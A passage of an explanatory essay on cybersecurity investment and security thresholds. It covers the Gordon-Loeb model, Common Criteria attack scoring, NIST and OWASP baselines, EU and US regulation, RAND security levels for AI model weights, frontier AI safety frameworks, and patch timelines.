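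Willemson also showed that the share can approach 100 percent if one drops a technical condition on the curve's smoothness. For example, a $380,000 project might reduce the clinic's risk at a steady rate until none is left. Each dollar would save about $1.05, so the clinic should pay for the whole project, which costs 95 percent of its expected loss. Kjell Hausken had already found counterexamples, but he changed more of the model's assumptions. In some of his counterexamples, the first dollars spent reduce risk very little and later ones reduce it much more.

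Fixed costs can also push the best level of spending above the ceiling, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledge. If the clinic had to pay a consultant $50,000 before any of its other spending had an effect, its best total would be $150,000, or 37.5 percent of its expected loss. If the consultant charged more than $100,000, the clinic would do better to spend nothing.

Projects that eliminate a whole class of flaw probably have this problem. A vendor that converts half of its database queries to a safe form has paid for half of the work, but an attacker needs only one unsafe query. The ceiling is therefore a poor reason to reject such a project. It is more useful for spending that a manager can increase gradually, such as staff time for reviewing alerts. Even for that spending, Willemson warns that we have no reason to assume any real system follows either of Gordon and Loeb's families of curves.

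### Inputs that are wrong by a factor of ten

The clinic is unlikely to know its figures as precisely as the example assumes. The best spend changes a great deal if one of them is ten times too high or too low:

| Change to the example | Best spend | Chance of a breach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 0.20 |
| A breach costs $10,000,000 | $532,000 | 0.06 |
| A breach costs $100,000 | $0 | 0.40 |
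| The initial chance of a breach is 0.04 | $0 | 0.04 |
| Spending is ten times as effective | $53,000 | 0.06 |
| Spending is a tenth as effective | $0 | 0.40 |

An error in the estimated cost of a breach can therefore change the best amount to spend from nothing to over half a million dollars. Whether anyone can know these probabilities well enough is a separate dispute, but in this model spending too little can lose more money than spending too much. Suppose the clinic spends $100,000. If a breach would cost only $100,000, the clinic is $80,000 worse off on average than if it had spent nothing. If a breach would cost $10,000,000, the clinic is about $935,000 worse off than with the best spend.

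The clinic can allow for this without knowing the true figure. If it thinks a breach is equally likely to cost $100,000, $1,000,000 or $10,000,000, the average cost is $3,700,000 and the best spend is about $285,000, nearly three times the answer from the middle estimate alone. A manager who replaces a wide range with its most likely value will tend to spend too little, because most of the expected loss comes from the expensive end of the range.

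### Losses that would close the clinic

These calculations treat a one in five chance of losing $1,000,000 as equivalent to a certain bill of $200,000. A large hospital group might accept this, since it can cover losses in bad years with money from good ones. But if the clinic has only $1,200,000, it could pay the bill, while a breach would leave it almost bankrupt, and it might not survive long enough for its losses to average out.

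Gordon and Loeb accept this objection. They assume a risk-neutral organisation, meaning one that cares only about the average result, and say that their model isn't meant for catastrophic losses or national assets. They add that a risk-averse organisation, which would accept a worse average result to avoid a large loss, should spend more on security. Other researchers have since produced risk-averse versions of the model, according to *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025).

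Risk aversion does not always mean spending more on prevention. Economists often represent it by valuing money according to its logarithm, so that losing half of it hurts equally whatever the starting amount. On that assumption, a clinic with $1,500,000 should spend about $119,000, more than the risk-neutral answer of $100,000. A clinic with $1,200,000 should spend only about $88,000, because if prevention fails, the poorer clinic will badly need the money it spent.

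Annual loss expectancy is much more useful to an insurer with many customers than to any one customer. Network World's *ALEatory ALE* (2006) explains the measure with a life insurer whose customer has a 0.5 percent chance of dying in the coming year, so a $1,000,000 policy has an expected cost of $5,000. The customer either dies or doesn't, but an insurer with 10,000 such customers can expect about 50 claims a year, and the actual number will usually be fairly close.

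Suppose an insurer offers to cover the clinic's whole loss for 25 percent more than the expected loss, and lowers the premium as the clinic's security improves. Each dollar of expected loss that the clinic prevents now cuts its premium by $1.25. The best amount to spend on security rises to about $124,000, and the premium is about $224,000. The total of roughly $347,000 is more than the $300,000 the clinic would pay on average without insurance, but a breach can no longer bankrupt it. If the insurer charged everyone the same premium, the clinic would have no financial reason to spend anything on prevention.

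Cyberattacks are harder to insure than deaths because they tend to come in bursts. If a thousand clinics use the same booking software, one flaw could produce a thousand claims in a week, and the premiums from an average year would not cover them. Callegaro and colleagues note that attacks often follow the discovery of a vulnerability or spread between connected systems. In their model, each attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks. They find that an organisation does better if it increases its security spending when attacks begin than if it fixes the amount in advance.

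A clinic that cannot get enough insurance could instead limit the chance of a loss it would not survive, using the kind of estimate FAIR provides, but this may be very expensive. On the clinic's original curve, reducing the chance of a breach to 5 percent would cost $700,000, and reducing it to 1 percent would cost $3,900,000, almost four times as much as the breach itself.

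## The view that a system must meet a fixed standard for its use

When the clinic works out how much spending on security pays for itself, it counts only its own money. A patient whose employer learns about her treatment may lose her job, but that costs the clinic nothing unless she sues or goes elsewhere. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, another chapter of *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson writes that one party often pays for protection while another carries the risk of failure, and he sees this as the reason outside evaluation is necessary.

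Supporters of fixed standards therefore want the security threshold to depend on how much harm a failure would do and who is likely to attack, regardless of what is cheapest for the owner. Under building codes, for example, a landlord must install a fire escape even if it would cost him more than his tenants' lawsuits. A standard also spares small organisations a calculation they would probably get wrong. The clinic can check a list of requirements much more easily than it can estimate its yearly chance of a breach. But somebody still has to decide how much harm matters and which attackers the requirements should stop.

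### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating products such as smartcards, firewalls and operating systems. A laboratory tests the product against a written set of claims, and a national body issues the certificate. The vendor may write the claims itself or adopt a profile that governments or customers have written for that type of product. The claims include one of five levels of vulnerability assessment, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the higher levels assume stronger attackers.

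Evaluators measure the strength an attacker needs by adding up points, using a table in Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). Suppose the clinic's vendor wants a certificate for the program that checks staff logins, and an evaluator finds a way to get in without a password:

- The attack takes three weeks from start to finish, which scores 4 points. An attack that takes less than a day scores 0, and one that takes more than six months scores 19.
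- Only an expert could carry it out, which adds 6. A layman's attack would add nothing.
- The attacker must know design details that the vendor shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, for 3 points.
- He needs access to the running system for two weeks, for 4 points.
- He has to develop an extensive attack program, which counts as specialised equipment and adds 4.

The total is 21. A second table converts it into a level of resistance:

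| Points for a successful attack | Attacker needed | Highest level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The login program therefore resists a Moderate attacker but not a High one. It fails if the vendor claimed AVA_VAN.5, but if the vendor claimed only AVA_VAN.4, the evaluator records the flaw as a residual vulnerability and the program can still pass. The easiest attack decides the result, so a second attack worth 12 points would lower the program to AVA_VAN.2.

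*CEM:2022* also works through an attack on a PIN of four to six digits. Users may not repeat a digit or choose a simple sequence, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit PINs. The terminal locks for an hour after a sixth wrong guess, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker who makes five guesses every five minutes never triggers the lock. Finding the PIN this way takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. Because a layman with ordinary equipment can do this within a week, the attack scores 1 point and the PIN fails at every level.

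The scores are less precise than they look. Common Criteria describes the point values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for different technologies. A product may also have several flaws that each score as hard to exploit but are much easier to exploit together.

Scores can also fall quickly. If someone publishes a ready-made program for the attack on the clinic's login, along with the design details, a layman can carry out the attack in an afternoon with an ordinary computer. The attack then scores 1 instead of 21, although the product hasn't changed. AI tools could have a similar effect without any publication. If a tool let a layman do the expert's work in the same three weeks, the score would fall to 15. If it also cut the time to a few hours, the score would fall to 8 and the login program would fail at every level.

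The scheme for smartcards partly allows for this by scoring an attack twice, once for discovering it and once for repeating it on another card. Slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, compare the two tables and describe attacks that scale to many devices as catastrophic. The general table has no points for scale, so an attack that breaks into one clinic's system scores the same as one that breaks into a thousand.

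The score also excludes the loss from an attack and the chance that anyone will attempt it. Whoever writes the claims has to consider the likely attackers and choose a level before the evaluator adds up any points. A Common Criteria evaluation can then show whether the login program reaches AVA_VAN.4, but choosing that level for a clinic requires judgment.

### Baselines that depend on the harm

US federal agencies start by rating the harm that a security failure would cause. Under FIPS 199, a standard that NIST published in 2004, an agency separately rates the potential loss of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The rating is low if the effect on the agency or on individuals would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. A loss of life counts as high. The system's overall rating is the highest of the three.

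If a federal agency ran the clinic, it might rate the impact of a booking site failure as low, because patients could phone instead. A leak of patients' bookings could cost people their jobs, so the agency would probably rate confidentiality as moderate. The whole site would then need the moderate baseline.

Each baseline is a list of controls from NIST's catalogue. The 2020 edition has 149 controls and enhancements for low systems, 287 for moderate ones and 370 for high ones. For example, the owner of a low system must make backups. The owner of a moderate system must also encrypt them and test that they are readable, and the owner of a high system must also practise restoring from them and keep copies of critical information in a separate place. Only the high baseline includes penetration testing, in which the owner pays people to attack the system. An agency can add or remove controls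 if it records its reasons and the official who authorises the system agrees.

This method has the opposite gap from Common Criteria. Two systems rated moderate-impact get the same baseline even if a foreign intelligence service wants to break into one and no attacker is interested in the other. NIST tells agencies that expect such attackers to add controls to the baseline, so these agencies need a threat model as well as an impact rating.

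The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), from the non-profit foundation OWASP, does a similar job for web applications. Version 5.0, published in 2025, has about 350 requirements in three levels. Level 1 contains about a fifth of them, level 2 adds about half, and level 3 adds the rest. Level 1 requires parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, and passwords of at least eight characters, so the clinic's four-digit PINs would fail it. Level 2 adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone, and level 3 requires a hardware device that resists phishing.

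The 2019 edition recommended level 2 for most applications and level 3 for those that hold sensitive medical data. Version 5.0 leaves the choice more to the organisation. The clinic might therefore choose level 2 because level 3 costs too much, so its finances would again affect the decision unless a regulator or a customer requires a particular level.

### What the law requires

Laws can require a standard, but they rarely define it precisely. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". They must also sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where their risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. A manufacturer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide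 turnover, whichever is higher.

The second requirement is stricter, because a manufacturer can't excuse a known exploitable flaw by showing that the repair costs more than it saves. However, it covers only known flaws, and a company that never searched its code would know of very few, so the Act also requires regular security testing. People can also disagree about whether a flaw is "exploitable", which means that an attacker could use it under practical conditions.

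The clinic's website may fall outside the Act because software that people reach only through a browser is not itself a product under these rules (Mondaq, *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now*, 2026). The Act does apply if the vendor sells the clinic a program to install on its own computers. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own legislation.

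The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. An assistant that only reschedules appointments would probably not count as high-risk. Article 9(5) requires measures that reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and for the system overall. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the developer must protect the system against manipulated training data and inputs designed to make the model fail. Neither article sets a numerical threshold, and in most cases the developer makes the first judgment about what is acceptable.

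US law is similarly open about medical devices. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to devices that contain software and can connect to the internet, such as many insulin pumps. The manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components, and must have processes that provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. If a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks, the manufacturer must repair it as soon as possible, without waiting for the next regular update. The FDA advises manufacturers in its guidance to assess how easily someone could exploit a flaw instead of estimating the probability of an attack, because past incidents are a poor basis for predicting new ones.

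Several of these duties had not started by December 2026:

| Rules | In force in December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, since 11 September 2026 | The security requirements, from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Neither Article 9(5) nor Article 15 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law |
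| AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | A duty of adequate cybersecurity, since August 2025 | Full application to models sold before that date, from August 2027 |
| US medical devices | Section 524B, since March 2023 | |

The dates for high-risk AI come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 and postponed the original dates. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that discovers attackers using a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) points out that a zero-day does not trigger this duty if nobody appears to have exploited it. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities will cover products on the market before 11 December 2027 only if the manufacturer later modifies them substantially.

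### Five levels for the weights of an AI model

The weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, are the numbers that training produced. They are an unusual asset to protect because anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot take them back.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed a standard for this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the data centre, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

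| Level | Attacker | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, a few months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the strongest states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

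Nevo and colleagues also list measures that should roughly achieve each level. They did not think any company could reach SL5 at the time, and expected that doing so would require help from national security agencies. Some of the preparation takes years, because a company can't quickly rebuild a data centre or replace its hardware. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to get American AI companies to SL5.

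In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the method to techniques for improving models. These are harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. The report identifies 44 kinds of attack and proposes another five levels. RAND calls this framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It can help a company work out what it would take to stop a criminal syndicate, but the company or its government still has to decide whether a particular model needs that much protection.

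The EU lets AI developers decide much of the standard their security must meet. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following its *Code of Practice*, published in 2025. Those who sign it set a "security goal" that names the attackers their security should withstand. The goal must cover insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state, and take account of what the model can do now and is likely to be able to do later. Developers don't have to do this for a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

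### Safeguards that depend on what a model can do

To set a fixed standard for a use, people have to know what the use is. Khlaaf, an engineer then at Trail of Bits, argues that they can't for general-purpose models, which have so many applications that nobody can assess all the risks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) recommends borrowing a method from the makers of self-driving cars, who specify the conditions in which a car should work properly. The clinic could specify that its assistant answers questions about appointments and never gives medical advice, and then assess the risks within those limits.

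The model's developer can't do this for every customer, so most large developers base their standards on capability. Their published frameworks set capability thresholds, which are dangerous abilities that require specified safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for example, recommends protection at about RAND's SL2 for a model that could greatly help people with few resources to cause mass casualties with biological or chemical weapons. It recommends about SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers.

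Anthropic applied its framework in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It released the model with stronger filters and with security intended to stop criminal groups and most other attackers outside governments. It did not claim that it could stop the most capable states.

These frameworks consider both the possible harm, indicated by the model's abilities, and the attacker, indicated by the security level. Federal baselines and Common Criteria treat these separately. But the frameworks rarely explain why their safeguards are enough. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and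 the median was 18 percent.

To show that a safeguard is enough, a developer has to state the most risk it will accept and give reasons to believe the safeguard keeps risk below that limit. A safety case, a structured argument with evidence, is one way to do this. All 12 developers scored below 25 percent on stating the limit. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so an outsider can't check whether a safeguard meets the limit. Many frameworks also say that the company "may consider" an important step such as a pause, so it could do nothing and still comply with its framework.

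The scores are better evidence of what companies have promised than of how well they protect their models. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes AI risk management, and three of them helped write the framework behind their criteria. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most developers could do much better without developing new practices.

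Vague wording also matters more now that these documents have legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. This gives developers a reason to word their commitments so vaguely that nobody can prove they broke them.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

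Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also argued that tests of dangerous abilities had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone, citing RAND's view of SL5 for the latter. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

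The argument about competition makes the standard depend on what rivals do, unlike a building code, though it may be right about the effects of a pause by one company. If every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others as a reason to continue, and none has to stop. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that several developers already measured risk relative to their competitors, and that this could weaken standards across the industry. Anthropic's reasons therefore support a rule that binds all developers at once better than they support leaving the decision to each company.

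### Certified products with serious flaws

Critics of fixed standards object that an organisation can comply with one and still be insecure. Target, an American retailer, passed the payment card industry's security audit in September 2013. Within about three months, thieves had taken some 40 million customers' card numbers. Visa's Ellen Richey had said in 2009 that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach. This defends the standard but makes it less useful, because passing an audit in September gives customers little reassurance if the company may no longer be compliant in November.

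Common Criteria involves much closer testing, but researchers have found serious flaws in products that passed at high levels:

- In 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced that a certified software library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak encryption keys. An attacker who had only the public half of a common type of key could work out the secret half for at most about $40,000 of computing. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on some 760,000 identity cards.
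- In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab showed how to copy the secret key from a YubiKey, a small device that people use to log in. The flaw was in another Infineon library. It had survived for 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

Supporters can reply that the second attack was difficult. Roche had to open the device and measure it with equipment worth roughly €10,000, and a thief would usually need the victim's password as well. Someone who switched from a YubiKey to a password alone because of this flaw would be much less secure. But these evaluations were supposed to consider skilled attackers with laboratory equipment. The 80 evaluations were probably not independent, since laboratories that follow the same method are likely to miss the same flaws.

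Comparing the number of vulnerabilities in products that met different requirements is a better test of certification than a few famous failures, because uncertified products fail too. Adam Janovsky and colleagues did this for Common Criteria in *sec-certs* (2024) by matching certificates to the US government's vulnerability database. They found that some requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. The requirements may not be the cause, because vendors who aim for a high level may be more careful anyway, and they tend to certify small products such as smartcards, which have less code to go wrong.

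Standards are probably most useful for preventing mistakes that engineers already understand. If the clinic's vendor had followed level 1 of ASVS, the site would have had neither four-digit PINs nor SQL injection, and the clinic wouldn't have needed to estimate its losses to rule them out. A list of requirements is weaker against a new kind of attack, because the people who write it can't include a defence they don't know about. Such a list can also encourage people to satisfy the auditor instead of looking for problems. Anderson warns in *System Evaluation and Assurance* that certifying a company's processes can, at worst, replace chaos with "more bureaucratic chaos". He thinks certification would be more convincing if companies could easily lose their certificates, as restaurants lose their places in a guide.

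Certificates can also get in the way of repairs. A laboratory evaluates one version of a product, and a security update creates another that the laboratory hasn't examined. *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, discusses the conflict between keeping a product certified and keeping it up to date. If the clinic's contract requires a certified login program, the clinic may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate.

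## The view that security is maintained in operation

A clinic would usually be safer with a repaired login program that has no certificate than with a certified one that has a known flaw. Engineers who take an operational view of security also think that no release stays secure enough forever, because people will keep finding flaws in it. They would judge the clinic's vendor mainly by how fast it finds, contains and repairs flaws, and set the security threshold as limits on those times.

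### How long each flaw stays open

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a flaw that has not yet been fixed on a given system. If 12 usable flaws appear in the clinic's software each year and each stays open for 30 days, an average of about one is open at any moment. If the clinic closes each flaw in 3 days, the average falls to about 0.1.

If flaws appear at random and independently, an attacker who tries the clinic on an arbitrary day has about a 63 percent chance (1 − e^(−0.99)) of finding at least one open flaw. With 3-day windows, the chance is about 9 percent. It would fall by the same amount if the vendor produced a tenth as many flaws, but the clinic can probably shorten its delays more easily than it can change how the vendor writes code.

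A single forgotten flaw can cancel the gain from faster repairs. If the clinic fixes 11 of the 12 flaws in 3 days each but overlooks the last one for a year, the average number of unfixed flaws is 1.09, slightly worse than if it had fixed every flaw in 30 days. A threshold such as "most flaws within three days" is therefore weak unless it also limits the slowest repairs.

The window opens when attackers can first use the flaw, which may be before the vendor has a fix. If attackers could use all 12 flaws a week before the fixes came out, a clinic that installed each fix within 3 days would still have an average of 0.33 flaws open at any time. Even if it installed each fix instantly, the average would be 0.23.

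### From a report to a repaired machine

A delay at any stage of a repair lengthens the window:

1. Intake: somebody receives a report of a possible flaw. The Linux kernel's security team now asks people who report flaws to copy in the developers responsible for the code and to send a first attempt at a fix, according to Kroah-Hartman, in *LLMs and the kernel security process*, a set of slides.
2. Triage: developers check whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Kroah-Hartman warns that even the best AI models are still wrong a quarter of the time, so a person has to check what they report.
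3. Fix: developers repair the code and release a new version. Stenberg and his colleagues brought curl's October 2026 release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw. They planned to tell Linux distributors and paying customers about it early, and to keep the details from everyone else until release day.
4. Deployment: the people who run the software install the new version.
5. Detection: they look for attackers who got in before the fix.
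6. Recovery: they remove the attackers and restore whatever was damaged.

A fix can fail to reach users even if the developers have done everything right. IT staff at a large American power company found a copy of libcurl with known vulnerabilities on a Windows computer and asked Stenberg to upgrade it. He couldn't, because thousands of Windows programs use libcurl, many install their own copy, and only the people who built a particular copy know how to replace it without breaking the program. He advised the company to find out which program was using the file. Until that program's supplier acted, the company would remain exposed to flaws that the curl developers had already fixed.

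Installing a fix does not remove an attacker who is already inside. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the 2025 cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, intruders had gone unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that organisations that discovered the intrusion themselves took about nine days, compared with 25 for those told by outsiders. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90, so nobody could look up how those intruders had got in.

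Repair and detection can also interfere with each other. Restarting a computer wipes its memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises US government guidance that an agency facing an urgent flaw should save this evidence before installing the fix. The agency has 24 hours to do both, and should report within 72 hours on whether anyone got in.

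Recovery depends mostly on backups, and ransomware gangs now try to destroy them first. Kutscher advises organisations to separate backups from their main login system and to use storage that nobody can alter. For the clinic, this might be a daily copy of the bookings that even its administrator's account cannot delete.

### Deciding which flaws to fix first

No organisation can fix every flaw at once, so each needs a way to rank them. The usual starting point is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* objects that attackers may never exploit a flaw that scores 9.8 but may already be exploiting one that scores 7.2. The curl project assigns each flaw one of four levels, from low to critical, instead of using CVSS.

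The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to *Introducing EPSS v4*, published by EPSS's makers at Empirical Security, a team that fixed every flaw with a CVSS severity score of 7 or more would cover 74.6 percent of the flaws that attackers exploited in the following 30 days, but only about 6 percent of the flaws it fixed would be ones that attackers exploited in that time.

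EPSS can make that list shorter. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* claims a 23 percent improvement for the version the company released in June 2026. But the score contains no information about the clinic, so a flaw with a high score may hardly matter on a computer that isn't connected to anything.

CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, usually called the KEV list, which had more than 1,500 entries by February 2026. An entry is better evidence of danger than a forecast because attackers have already used the flaw, but this also means that it comes too late to protect the first victims.

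CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, prefers a decision tree to a score. In its method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a team answers a few questions about a flaw and the system it affects, including the flaw's possible effects on the organisation's work and people's safety. In CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, the answers lead to one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. Two teams can give the same answers and still choose different priorities. CERT/CC's *Tree customization* treats this as legitimate if each team writes down its choice and sticks to it, because some teams will accept more risk than others. Each team therefore still has to choose its own threshold, which SSVC helps it apply consistently.

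CISA (2026) made this choice for US civilian agencies in June, in a directive called BOD 26-04. Its earlier rule had given agencies two weeks for every recent flaw on the KEV list, however dangerous. The new deadlines depend on four questions. CISA publishes the answers to three of them for each flaw, and the agency has to work out for itself whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations:

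| Reachable from the internet | Attackers can automate the attack | Control the attacker gains | Deadline if on the KEV list | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, and check for intruders | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, and check for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, and check for intruders | 60 days |
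| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The clinic doesn't have to follow the directive, but it could use its table of deadlines. Suppose the clinic's booking site has a flaw that lets a script read some patients' appointments, and nobody is known to have exploited it. The clinic would have 14 days to fix it. If CISA added the flaw to the KEV list, the clinic would have 3 days. If the clinic took the site off the internet before the flaw was added to the list, it would have 60 days.

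Most flaws can wait under these rules. CISA tried them at one large agency. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) reports that only 1 percent of the flaws on the agency's machines needed repair within three days, while more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. One agency is a small sample, and an organisation with more machines on the internet would have more urgent repairs to make.

### Approval that an owner can lose

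US officials traditionally approved a government system for a fixed period, often three years, after reading a large file of documents about it. Under continuous authorisation, a system stays approved only while its owner keeps producing evidence that the owner is monitoring it and dealing with new risks.

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US agencies, is moving towards this view. FedRAMP (2026) considers monthly vulnerability scans insufficient, and from 7 December 2026 it requires providers to evaluate and repair flaws continuously. Providers must also assume that attackers can automate an exploit, unless the provider has evidence to the contrary. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certificate under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke the certificate.

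A certificate of this kind doesn't hinder repairs, because the provider has to make them to keep it. But the deadlines cover only flaws that somebody has found, as does the Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities. A provider that searches badly may therefore meet every deadline while its service stays easy to attack.

### Whether repairs can outrun attackers

Kroah-Hartman doubts that the usual cycle of discovery, disclosure, repair and deployment is fast enough. His slides put the mean time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018 and minus 7 days in 2026, and he concludes that the cycle "was designed for a slower adversary".

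The figures match a series from Mandiant and Google, though he has some of the dates wrong. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives Mandiant's averages as 63 days for 2018–19, 44 for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 for 2021–22. Help Net Security gives minus 1 day for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 for 2025. Google measures from the release of the fix, so a negative number means exploitation began before the fix was released.

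The average can be negative even when most fixes come out before attackers start using the flaws. It covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few that attackers used in secret for a long time can pull it down. For example, if attackers start using nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is minus 7 days, but anyone who installed each fix within two days would have been ahead of the attackers on nine of the ten flaws.

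*Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on a Google forum, reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws Mandiant studied from 2023 were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before a fix was available. Attackers first used the other 41 after a fix was available. CPO Magazine reports that they exploited 12 percent of these within a day of the fix's release, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. An organisation that installed every fix within a week would therefore have been ahead of the first known attack on about 29 of the 138 flaws.

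The first attack on a flaw usually hits somebody else, so a fix released afterwards can still protect an organisation. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a zero-day in Microsoft's SharePoint Server, and three more began exploiting it after Microsoft had released fixes. An organisation that installed the fixes promptly could have kept out the last three.

Most organisations are much slower than that. The more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches fully repaired only 26 percent of their KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, and attackers began 31 percent of breaches by exploiting a flaw, up from 20 percent.

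The security company Qualys supplied some of Verizon's data. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, argues that Qualys's customers are working as fast as before but have far more to do. They repaired more flaws than ever, and their median repair time stayed at nine days. This median is probably so much lower than Verizon's because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, whereas a full repair has to include the slowest machine. Over four years, the number of cases (one KEV flaw on one machine) rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, though some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines. The share of cases still open after 28 days rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025.

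About 9 percent of the cases had no prospect of being repaired soon. At the same rate, about one of the clinic's 12 flaws each year would stay open indefinitely, and after five years it would have about five open flaws, however quickly it fixed the rest.

Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap, and Qualys sells a product for this. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, looks at the same figures, calls patching faster "impossible" at these volumes, and wants organisations to reduce what attackers can reach instead. Even the best organisations fix only 30 to 40 percent of KEV cases in the first week. Automation would help with routine updates, but it wouldn't have helped the power company with its unexplained copy of libcurl.

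### Why owners wait on purpose

Some delays are deliberate, because updates can also cause damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals. Organisations therefore test updates first and install them at agreed times when a failure would do least harm. In ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout says the question is now whether a company can absorb fixes much faster "without breaking the business".

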